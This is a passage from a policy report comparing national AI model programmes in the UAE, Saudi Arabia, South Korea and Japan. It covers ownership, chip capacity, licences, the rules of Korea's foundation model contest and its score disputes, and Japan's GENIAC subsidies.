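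Falcon H1R is also covered by this Falcon licence. Aletihad calls the model open-source, but OSAI Index's *Falcon* entry does not count the licence as open. The difference matters most to other governments, because the licence lets the institute revise the acceptable use policy after a user has downloaded the model. A foreign ministry that builds a service on Falcon therefore accepts rules that an Abu Dhabi government body can change. The institute could hardly stop the ministry from running a copy on its own machines, but a company that sells services based on Falcon would have to take a breach of the licence more seriously.

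### G42: renting out computers and building models

G42 is formally a private company, but Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed controls it, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). He chairs G42, serves as the UAE's national security adviser, and chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). This council is separate from the one that oversees the Technology Innovation Institute. He therefore leads both the state's AI council and the company carrying out the state's largest AI project, and can coordinate the two without formal instructions.

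Most of G42's visible business is infrastructure. Its subsidiary Khazna builds data centres, and another, Core42, provides computing to customers. Core42 has begun to look for customers in the United States, and took 20 megawatts of capacity in a converted Minneapolis office building, according to Bloomberg Law's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026). Data centre firms measure capacity in electrical power because it limits how many chips a site can hold. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, has presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

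G42's model business is smaller. Its main product is Jais, a family of Arabic and English models that G42 has developed since 2023 with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and Cerebras, an American chipmaker. The first Jais model had 13 billion parameters, and the largest Jais 2 model, released in December 2025, has 70 billion.

G42 does not depend on Jais succeeding. Besides distributing OpenAI's models in the UAE, its subsidiary Inception42 will build AI products with OpenAI for large organisations there, as Stanciuc reported. A ministry that chooses OpenAI over Jais may still be a G42 customer. This arrangement makes sense for G42, but it gives the company less reason to improve Jais than it would have if it relied on the model.

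### MBZUAI and the K2 models

MBZUAI is a public research university named after the UAE's president. Khaldoon Al Mubarak of Mubadala, who also sits on G42's board, chairs its trustees. The university's Institute of Foundation Models, founded by Eric Xing, builds the K2 models and is now Abu Dhabi's most ambitious model team, at least by size.

K2 Think, an early K2 model released in September 2025, started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. K2 V2 followed in December with 70 billion parameters, and the university also published its training data and code, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R*. K2 Horizon, a set of six models, was released in September 2026. The smallest can run on a smartwatch, and the largest has 375 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Falcon 180B. According to the Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI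 institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), the release also includes intermediate checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can use them to retrace how a model developed. Xing told Reuters that the aim was to set a reference point for what a truly open release looks like.

Oddly for two bodies in the same emirate, the institute behind Falcon moved to smaller models over three years and did not publish its training code, while the university moved to larger models and published nearly everything. Abu Dhabi also pays for at least two separate lines of Arabic models, Jais and Falcon-H1 Arabic, and Saudi Arabia has a third. South Korea's ministry drops a team when it judges the others better, but nobody in Abu Dhabi seems to have the job of choosing between Falcon and G42's models. The crown prince chairs the council above Falcon,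 and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42. Ownership gives each patron firm control of one lab but does less to coordinate the labs. A sympathetic observer could call this healthy competition, and K2's openness does let the other two teams borrow from it.

### MGX and the other investments

Abu Dhabi also invests in foreign AI companies through MGX, a technology investment company it set up in 2024 with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners and Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman. MGX has invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and is a partner in Stargate, the American data centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The Straits Times reported that the UAE's promises in return for Nvidia chips included investing in Stargate's American sites.

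Abu Dhabi also invests in AI through companies other than MGX. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s Judan buys major stake in US AI investor* (2026) reports that Judan, a $237 billion financial holding company that Sheikh Tahnoon also leads, agreed to buy 50.1 percent of Alpha Wave Global, a Miami asset manager with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. The $237 billion includes banking, insurance and other businesses, so it doesn't measure Abu Dhabi's AI spending, but it gives an idea of how much money the sheikh can direct.

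A shareholding gives Abu Dhabi part of the profits if American models succeed, and perhaps a chance to be heard by the companies that make them. It does not guarantee access to the models, since the US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic made no exception for investors.

### The UAE–US campus and Stargate UAE

G42's largest project is a data centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, which the US and UAE presidents unveiled in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. At full capacity, it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that costs $30 billion.

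G42 builds the campus, and American companies help to run it. Its partners in Stargate UAE are OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The original announcement from the U.S. Department of Commerce reserves the computing for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, and the announcement says they will be able to serve nearly half of the world's people from the campus. Emirati users can get computing there, but mostly as customers of an American company or an approved Emirati cloud provider.

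By early December 2026, G42 had finished two buildings with room for the first 200 megawatts (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* describes the site as entering its commissioning phase, in which engineers test the power, cooling and equipment before customers move in. G42 had promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026, so it finished construction on time but may narrowly miss the date for operation. The OpenAI models that already check food imports for the Abu Dhabi government presumably run in an older Emirati data centre.

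The other 4.8 gigawatts are much less certain. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan after Iranian attacks on data centres in the Gulf. Four of them said the single campus would now probably become a network of sites across the country. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it keeps the details under continuous review. The two accounts may not conflict on the first phase, which Reuters' sources also expected to go ahead with some extra protection.

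### Humain

PIF owns 51 percent of Humain and Aramco owns 49 percent, under a deal they closed at the start of November 2026. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reports that Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash this year, along with computing and digital assets. The cash alone would value Humain at $5.3 billion, and the other assets raise that figure by an unknown amount. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both PIF and Humain.

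The Saudi state is Humain's owner, lender and, through Aramco, customer. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) notes that Aramco expects to use Humain's infrastructure in its industrial operations. A week later, a state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Such arrangements can get a project started when private lenders would hesitate, but they are little evidence of whether the business is profitable, and foreign customers are a better sign.

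The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, began Humain's model line, ALLAM, before Humain existed. Humain Chat, the chatbot built on ALLAM, has a potential audience of more than 400 million Arabic speakers. Saudi Gazette reported in *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) that Humain also trains the chatbot with Nvidia's Nemotron open models. The kingdom's national chatbot therefore depends on Nvidia for models as well as chips.

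In May 2025 Humain planned to install several hundred thousand Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia over five years, with a capacity of 500 megawatts. In November it raised the plan to as many as 600,000 chips over three years. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reports that the new figure includes sites in the United States, so the two totals are not directly comparable. The United States had at that time approved up to 35,000 chips. Humain also announced a Saudi data centre of more than 500 megawatts with xAI, which would train and run its Grok models there, and an Amazon-run zone in Riyadh with up to 150,000 Nvidia chips.

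**Delivery.** The firm orders are far smaller. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced its first shipment of current Nvidia chips in December 2025 without giving a number. Ten months later, Humain planned another 84 megawatts of capacity, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that installation of about 6,000 Blackwell chips, using 14 megawatts, will start at the end of 2026. About 21,000 Vera Rubin chips, using 70 megawatts, will follow in mid-2027 if the parties reach final agreements. The total of about 27,000 chips is less than 5 percent of 600,000.

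Most of the buildings are at an early stage too. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that Humain and a partner, DataVolt, have started on the first 100 megawatts of a campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast. The Dutch cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts there, and the site should open in phases from late 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). In Riyadh, Humain was still inviting bids in October for another 100-megawatt site, worth about $1 billion, as MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported. The xAI project, which would be six times the size of everything in the October plan, is missing from all these autumn announcements, though that does not prove it has stalled.

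Humain aims to have 3 gigawatts by 2030. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 million per megawatt, that would cost $90 billion. Aramco's cash and the state loans total $3.3 billion, enough for about 110 megawatts. The goal is still possible, because customers may pay for some of the chips and PIF can add more money. The loans suggest that Humain expects getting power to be a harder problem than getting chips. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a post on Nexithon Technologies' company blog, reports that the larger loan pays for grid connections for up to 1 gigawatt, while the smaller one pays for chips for only 25 megawatts.

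### Labs, landlords or investors?

| Body | Who controls it | Largest recent model | Computing business | Chiefly a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi government | Falcon-H1, 34 billion parameters | None; trained Falcon on Amazon's cloud | Lab |
| MBZUAI | Abu Dhabi, through a public university | K2 Horizon, 375 billion | None | Lab |
| G42 | Sheikh Tahnoon | Jais 2, 70 billion | 200 MW finished on a campus planned for 5 GW | Landlord |
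| MGX | Abu Dhabi; Sheikh Tahnoon is chairman | None | Partner in Stargate in the United States | Investor |
| Humain | PIF, 51 percent; Aramco, 49 percent | ALLAM, 34 billion | 84 MW planned for 2026–27; goal of 3 GW by 2030 | Landlord |

The two organizations that are mainly labs have the least computing power, and G42 and Humain build most of theirs for others to use. Humain's new chips each use between 2.3 and 3.3 kilowatts, including their share of the supporting equipment. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would power 60,000 to 86,000 chips. If 60,000 of them each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could train Falcon 180B from scratch in about 18 hours. Stargate UAE costs at least a thousand times as much as that training run did. Neither country has published a model that needs nearly this much capacity, so the business case has to rest on renting it out.

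Emirati and Saudi officials could argue that renting out computing power now will fund research later, just as Amazon and Google built large cloud businesses that now support their own models. This would be harder for the UAE, because the terms of its campus reserve the computing for American companies and approved providers. Humain has more freedom to use the capacity its customers don't take. Of the chips it plans for 2027, 20 megawatts, or about 6,000 Vera Rubins, would go to its own cloud service. By comparison, South Korea gives each of its teams about 1,000 older chips. Humain will want to rent out its 6,000 as well, but from late 2027 a chip shortage would no longer be a good explanation for a small ALLAM.

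## What counts as a country's own model: South Korea's competition

South Korea's government owns none of the labs in its national AI competition, so it has to put its requirements in writing. In June 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project to develop models that perform at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading ones. It chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, NC AI and Naver Cloud, part of the search company Naver. The ministry planned to evaluate the teams about every six months and drop one each time until two remained.

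Each team is a consortium. The one behind SK Telecom's first entry had eight members, including the game developer Krafton, the chip designer Rebellions and Seoul National University, according to SK Telecom (2025). The state offers the teams chips, training data and help with the cost of hiring researchers from abroad. Chips are the largest expense. In August 2026 an official put the cost of renting about 1,000 Nvidia B200s for six months at 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, according to 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*, on the Korean technology site iNews24.

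### Five things a team can borrow

In its call for applicants, the ministry defined an independent model as one that a Korean team designs and pre-trains itself (pre-training is the long first stage of training, on broad data). It ruled out models made by fine-tuning a foreign one, which means training it further. Digital Today reports that the ministry then applied three tests. For the technical test, it considered who designed and trained the model; for the policy test, whether Koreans could keep developing and running it without outside interference; and for the ethical test, whether the team obeyed licences and credited its sources.

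A team can borrow from another developer in at least five ways. It can copy an architecture, the design that sets how many layers a network has and what each one computes. It can start from another model's trained weights and continue training. It can use an existing component, such as an encoder, which turns pictures or sound into lists of numbers that a language model can process. It can train on data that someone else collected. Or it can train its model to imitate another model's answers, which is called distillation.

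The Korean rule is strictest about weights. One formula describes the small adjustments that training makes to each of them:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *ηg*ₜ

Here *w*ₜ is a weight after *t* steps, *g*ₜ measures how the model's error changes with that weight, and *η* sets the size of the step. A model is trained from scratch if none of its weights has a starting value, *w*₀, that comes from earlier training. These starting values are usually random. Fine-tuning uses the same formula, but *w*₀ comes from a finished model. The same is true of a frozen component, except that the developer in effect sets *η* to zero, so the weights never change.

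| Borrowed element | Under the Korean rule | Dependence it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Allowed with credit, though the ministry prefers original designs | Little, since nobody can withdraw a published design |
| Starting weights | Forbidden | The team may never learn to train a model from the beginning |
| Components | Allowed if the team trains their weights itself | The team needs another supplier, or new skills, to replace them |
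| Training data | The team should obtain and process its own | Owners can refuse to license more |
| Another model's answers | None of the three tests mentions them | The next version may need a newer foreign model to imitate |

K2 Think, which an Abu Dhabi university built from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, would clearly fail this rule. Naver Cloud's model was much harder to judge.

### Naver Cloud's encoders

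On 15 January 2026 the ministry announced the results of the first round. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7. NC AI had too few points to continue. Naver Cloud had enough, but it had stated in its technical report that it used the weights of an existing open model, unchanged, in its video and audio encoders. Korean newspapers had already traced the vision encoder to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The ministry disqualified Naver Cloud, so the round eliminated two teams instead of the planned one.

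Asked about the decision, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that developers often use outside encoders and that Naver's mistake was to leave the weights frozen, according to the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026). Naver explained that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the model, but the evaluation was already over and the ministry did not consider the explanation. Naver accepted the result and chose not to apply again, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

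Ryu left it unclear how much a team must retrain borrowed weights for a model to count as its own. In one answer, Ryu faulted Naver for not updating the weights. Elsewhere, Ryu said that a team must reset them completely and rebuild them with its own data. A team that trained a foreign encoder a little further would meet the first standard but not the second. The ministry promised to score later entries by how much of the training a team had done itself, and so more or less conceded that independence is a matter of degree.

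### The copying allegations

Two of the teams that passed had also faced accusations. In early January the head of Sionic AI, another Korean start-up, argued that Upstage had derived its Solar Open model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The argument relied on a close match between the two models' normalisation weights, a tiny set of numbers that keep signals in the network at a steady size. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated lists that average zero.

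Normalisation weights usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so lists of them from unrelated models have high cosine similarity. If two independent lists both have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, their cosine similarity is roughly *μ*²/(*μ*² + *σ*²). With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the similarity is about 0.99. Upstage made the same kind of objection and showed its training records at a public session. Its accuser apologised within days.

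Critics of SK Telecom pointed to similarities between its A.X K1 and models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. SK Telecom replied that the similarities were in open-source code for running the model, and that it had trained the weights from scratch. Ryu said the ministry had checked the technical reports of all the other teams and found that they had designed and trained their models themselves. The experts faulted Upstage and SK Telecom for how they credited other people's work, but treated this as an ethical shortcoming, not a reason to fail them.

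### Does the rule measure dependence?

Naver was at little risk of losing access to the foreign encoders, because they were open-source and had no licence restrictions, so it could have kept using its copies indefinitely. Security is a better reason to object. Nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden flaw, and a frozen foreign component keeps any flaws its maker left in it, by accident or on purpose. An army might reasonably refuse such a component even if a hospital would accept it.

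The rule makes most sense as a test of whether a team can build a model. Ryu objected to teams "free-riding on someone else's training experience". If Alibaba stopped publishing encoders, a team that had never trained one would have to learn how. But Naver had trained its own language model, which is most of the work, and said it already had encoders. So it probably had the skill the rule is meant to protect.

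Distillation is the larger gap in the rule. A team could start with random weights, train on millions of answers from an American or Chinese model, and still pass. It might then need that model's successor to improve its own, which would be a heavier dependence than Naver's on two encoders. The ministry's experts can check starting weights by reading the training logs, but they would struggle to trace the origin of every text in a training set of trillions of tokens. The rule is a fair entry condition but a poor measure of sovereignty. It also doesn't cover reliance on Nvidia's chips, the one dependence that all the teams share.

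### How the second round worked

The ministry held an extra selection to fill the vacant place, open to the two eliminated teams as well as newcomers, and chose the start-up Motif Technologies. In October a parliamentary audit found that five of the eight judges in that selection had sat on earlier panels. Three of them had judged the round that eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI (최, 2026, *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*). Some overlap is natural because few people in the country are qualified to judge such models, but it was awkward in a selection that promised eliminated teams a fresh start.

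Four teams entered new models for the second round, and the ministry announced the result on 18 August 2026. It built up each team's score in five steps:

1. **External index, 25 points.** The ministry took each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which runs to 100, and divided it by four.
2. **Korean benchmark, 15 points.** The National Information Society Agency (NIA) tested the models in eight areas, including mathematics, long texts, Korean and safety.
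3. **Experts, 35 points.** Ten outside experts read the teams' documents and questioned them over about five days. They gave up to 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for wider impact. The ministry discarded the highest and lowest marks and averaged the rest.
4. **AI professionals, 15 points.** The heads of 49 AI start-ups tried each model on a website and rated it from 1 to 5.
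5. **The public, 10 points.** The ministry drew 200 people at random from about 1,400 applicants, and 185 of them rated the models in the same way.

The ministry at first published only averages and gaps. Nine days later it released the full scores, which Kim (2026) reports in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*.

| Team | Index (25) | NIA (15) | Experts (35) | Professionals (15) | Public (10) | Total |
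|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

Motif scored 47.4 on the index, and LG AI Research, the lowest-ranked team to survive, scored 31.0. Dividing the index scores by four reduced Motif's 16.4-point lead to 4.1 points. Motif then scored below LG by 2.4 points with the experts, 2.9 with the professionals, 1.9 with the public and 0.1 on the Korean benchmark, so it finished 3.2 points behind overall.

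The two user panels decided the outcome. Without them, LG would have been eliminated instead of Motif, with Upstage on 51.8 points, Motif on 51.7, SK Telecom on 51.5 and LG on 50.1. Ryu said that no one category had been decisive, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Ryu also said, correctly, that the public panel had not changed the result, since Motif would still have come last on the other 90 points.

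### Motif's objection

Motif at first accepted its elimination, but nine days later it filed an objection, though it ruled out returning to the competition (유 (2026), in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*). It asked for the detailed scores and the experts' reasons. It also criticised the conversion of the index and the user test, in which the panels knew whose model they were trying (Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

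The conversion shrank Motif's lead because no model scores close to 100 on the index. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) lists the best score at the time as 63, for a Claude Opus model. That score would have earned less than 16 of the 25 points. Even if the ministry had given all 25 points for a score of 63 and scaled the others to match, Motif would still have finished last, 0.8 points behind LG.

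The complaint about the user test is more serious. A blind test would have saved Motif only if the developers' names accounted for more than two-thirds of the gap between its user scores and LG's. Nobody has measured that effect, but the scores give some reason to doubt it was that large. The start-up heads rated Motif 0.96 points out of 5 below LG, and the public rated it 0.94 below. If fame were the main cause, it should presumably have swayed the public more than the start-up heads, who work with AI models every day. Upstage, also a start-up, scored close to the two big companies. A clumsy website could explain Motif's low ratings just as well, because the panels judged the whole service, not just the model.

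The ministry replied that the project was meant to produce useful models as well as capable ones. It had discussed the criteria with the teams and announced the final version before the evaluation, and no team had objected. The ministry released the scores on the day Motif asked for them, once the other teams had agreed. It promised to decide on the objection within 15 days, and Motif stayed out of the third round.

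A second dispute concerned training models to do well on a particular test. People in the industry said that AfterQuery, an American data company, had approached teams in July with data and methods that could raise their benchmark scores. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and it reported no sign of systematic memorisation. 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*, quotes an industry source who points out that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers and so can't tell what it was trained on. No published evidence shows that any team, including Motif, bought such help.

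Academics disagreed less than the teams did about what to change. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University suggested using a foreign index as a pass mark or giving it a weight of at most 20 to 30 percent, because a higher weight would direct the national budget towards a foreign leaderboard (서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). The ministry's 25 points already fell within that range. Lee also wanted usability measured by reproducible figures, such as response time and running cost. That would address much of Motif's complaint and cost less than another panel.

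### The three surviving models

SK Telecom has the largest model of the three, judging by the sizes the teams have published. Its first entry, A.X K1, had 519 billion parameters but used only 33 billion for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes a huge model cheaper to run by sending each token through only a few parts of the network. Its successor, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters. In *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*, 안 and 서 (2026) report that A.X K2 improved on A.X K1 by 32.2 percentage points on average over 14 benchmarks, and by about 83.9 points on long texts and agent tasks. On a 100-point scale, the second gain is possible only if A.X K1 scored about 16 or less, so it mainly reflects how weak A.X K1 was at those tasks.

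SK Telecom published A.X K1's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence. It calls A.X K1 a "teacher" for smaller models, which means other Korean companies can distil it instead of a foreign model.

LG's first K-EXAONE had 236 billion parameters, with 23 billion in use at a time, and was released under LG's own licence. K-EXAONE 2.0 is much larger. Lim Woo-hyung, who helps lead the lab, called the increase in size unavoidable for anyone who wants to compete with frontier models, and admitted that the improvement since the first round might look modest. The experts liked K-EXAONE 2.0 best, although it came last on the external index.

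Upstage started with a smaller model, Solar Open, which had 102 billion parameters, used 12 billion at a time and came under a modified Apache licence. Solar Open2 came second on the index, and Upstage has connected it to the web portal Daum. The company also works with FuriosaAI, a Korean maker of AI chips, which offers a possible way to run Korean models without Nvidia, though not necessarily to train them.

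### The ministry's doubts

None of the four models had come close to the original target of 95 percent of frontier performance. Money Today calculated that reaching it would have required a score above 57 on the index, ten points higher than Motif's. On the day Motif objected, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon publicly asked whether a contest designed a year and a half earlier still suited a field that changes every three to six months. In late September Korean media reported that the ministry might cancel the third round, which Bae denied. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, said that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the project began and wrote that "what was lacking was our strategy," Nam reported.

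Ryu told reporters on 2 October that the ministry had asked companies and experts whether it could close the gap by giving the competing teams more chips. They had agreed that it needed to concentrate its resources instead. Ryu now thought that 1,000 chips per team could not produce a frontier model (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The ministry therefore planned the separate 4.7 trillion won frontier programme, to start in March 2027.

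The ministry first considered giving this work to the two finalists. According to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, Bae told parliament on 23 October that giving them ten times as many chips would have looked like favouritism, so the ministry decided to hold an open call and buy shares instead of making grants. The finalists will have to apply like everyone else, though the ministry may give them some advantage. Large companies and start-ups can both compete, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the investment.

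The frontier programme's goal is modest. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and hoped to come close to the best Chinese models, including the open ones. Even that may cost far more than the public budget. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member of parliament, put the total at 16 trillion won, with 11 trillion from private investors, and asked whether the government would pressure companies to pay. 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, a mid-October column for the business site Newsway, that firms still didn't know how the ministry would choose among them or what they stood to gain.

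### What has happened since October

Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December and kept the ministry's AI spending at the proposed 9.4 trillion won. The frontier programme's share is reported as 4.6 trillion won (김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, ZDNet Korea). That is probably unchanged from the September plan, which had 3.85 trillion for chips and 0.8 trillion for about a trillion tokens of training data (서 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). Those amounts add up to 4.65 trillion, which can be rounded either way. Parliament did cut the spending of the new fund that is to buy the shares, from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion (박 (2026), in *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증*).

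The third round will keep the same general form, with a deeper expert review and a fairer user test. In early November the ministry and the teams were discussing whether to hide the names of the companies and their models (김, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*). The ministry had resisted this because a tester can often work out which model is answering. On 26 November the agency that runs the contest said it had settled the framework but would not say whether the test would be blind (이, 2026, *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "독파모 평가 지적사항 해소 방안 논의 중"*).

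The two timetables now overlap. The teams have until the end of January to finish their models, and the ministry expects to name the two finalists in mid-February. According to 이 (2026), *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, the ministry also planned to invite bids for the frontier programme as soon as the budget passed and to choose a winner around February. A team that wants both has to write a bid for a trillion-won project during the last weeks of work on its contest entry.

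### Do the programmes duplicate each other?

Critics say they do. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects users to prefer a frontier model if one appears, and sees little reason to continue the older project just to honour an earlier policy. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to consider upgrading the existing models and to say what the new programme should achieve, and by when (Lee). Ryu partly supported them, saying that both programmes have the same goal but differ in ambition and in how they use resources.

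Bae argues that many industries need a cheap, fast and secure model suited to their work, and have no use for a giant one. This is a good argument for smaller models but a weaker one for a second set of developers, because whoever builds a frontier model can distil smaller ones from it, as SK Telecom already proposes to do with A.X K1.

The direct cost of keeping both programmes is small. At 40 billion won per team for six months, chips for two finalists would cost 160 billion won a year, between 3 and 4 percent of the frontier budget. Duplication would put more strain on staffing and private investment, because the programmes would compete for the same few hundred Korean researchers and companies that fund one would have less for the other. But keeping the finalists also gives the country a fallback if the single frontier project fails, and cancelling a promised prize would make companies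 wary of the next contest.

Whether anyone uses the finalists' models will depend partly on the government. It has budgeted 250 billion won in 2027 for "AI for Everyone", a free national chatbot service for up to 10 million users a day. Consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT will build the service with Korean models. Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University would rather ministries built fewer public chatbots and bought commercial Korean services, so that start-ups have a first customer they can point to when selling to others. The finalists do not yet know how much support they will get after February. In January 2026 the ministry said support would continue through 2027, but in October Ryu was still considering whether to keep the original terms.

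## Subsidy without ownership: Japan's model programmes

Japan's government pays part of the costs of the companies that build the country's large language models and attaches conditions to the money, but it does not own the companies. Its main programme, GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge), began in February 2024 under the economy ministry (METI) and NEDO, a public agency that funds industrial research. METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) lists four cycles so far. In 2026 the ministry added a far bigger scheme, worth 1 trillion yen ($6.3 billion) over five years. Its best-known beneficiary is Noetra, a new company.

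### What GENIAC pays for

Developers propose a model, and NEDO refunds part of the cost of training it. For the third cycle, from August 2025 to March 2026, the agency set aside up to 10 billion yen ($63 million) for all winners combined. Smaller firms and universities could recover two-thirds of their eligible costs, and large companies half, according to NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI基盤モデルの開発（GENIAC）」に係る公募要領* (2025). Only computing fees and outsourced data preparation were eligible, so developers covered their researchers' salaries themselves. Applicants had to commit to developing foundation models in Japan over the long term, but Japanese subsidiaries of foreign companies could apply.

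The fourth cycle has about the same budget and the same rates. Ten billion yen spread over 16 projects comes to 625 million yen each, or about $4 million. South Korea's ministry spends roughly seven times as much on six months of chips for a single team.

Recipients have to find their own chips. In the third cycle METI told them to deal directly with commercial providers and barred them from buying time on the computers of universities and public research institutes. Some of the money goes abroad. MLex's *Japanese AI startups chosen by METI to develop domestic generative AI* reported that the government would subsidise the first winners, five start-ups and two research institutions, to use Google Cloud. Applicants who planned to pay a cloud company in foreign currency still had to state their assumed exchange rate on the 2025 application form. Paying foreign providers is awkward for a programme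 meant to build domestic capability, but developers needed chips immediately and Japan had few.

### How the conditions steer developers

NEDO influences what companies build mostly through how it scores proposals. In the fourth cycle, it gives extra points for testing a model with real users, and more if those users are abroad. It also gives some points for promising to raise wages. Projects normally last six months. A team can have up to a year only if it both trains its model from scratch and tests it with users, according to NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026).

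Winners keep the rights to what they develop. They have to share some of their know-how, for example in blog posts or talks, but they need not release the model, its data or its code. They must also restrict access to their most important technology and try to keep the employees who know it, with better pay if necessary.

Under these conditions the companies make the main decisions, so few GENIAC recipients count as state-backed on the aims test. A start-up that could not otherwise afford the chips might pass the money test, but a large company that recovers at most half of its computing bill and none of its salary costs probably would not.

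GENIAC has also moved away from general-purpose models. Its second cycle already included projects on animation, pharmaceutical work and reading forms, according to METI's *List of developers selected for the computational resource support program*. In the fourth cycle, the start-up ABEJA is building a car maintenance agent with a used-car dealer (Washinmura, *ABEJA Selected for Fourth Phase of NEDO's 'GENIAC' Project*, 2026). METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes* (2026) describes two further branches, one for preparing industrial data and one for models that control vehicles, drones and ships. This second branch runs for up to three years, and its recipients include the self-driving company Turing (Washinmura, *Turing Selected for Research and Development of Robot Foundational Models (GENIAC)*, 2026). GENIAC also has a prize fund of 800 million yen, part of which rewards AI agents built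 on domestic models (NEDO, 2026).

### Subsidised data centres

The ministry has spent more on computers than on models. Slides by 杉之尾, a METI official, show that a supplementary budget for fiscal 2023 provided 156.6 billion yen for computing and 29 billion to support developers. Of the computing money, 116.6 billion was for private companies. The other 40 billion was for the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public laboratory, to make its machine, then the country's largest for AI, about five times as powerful.

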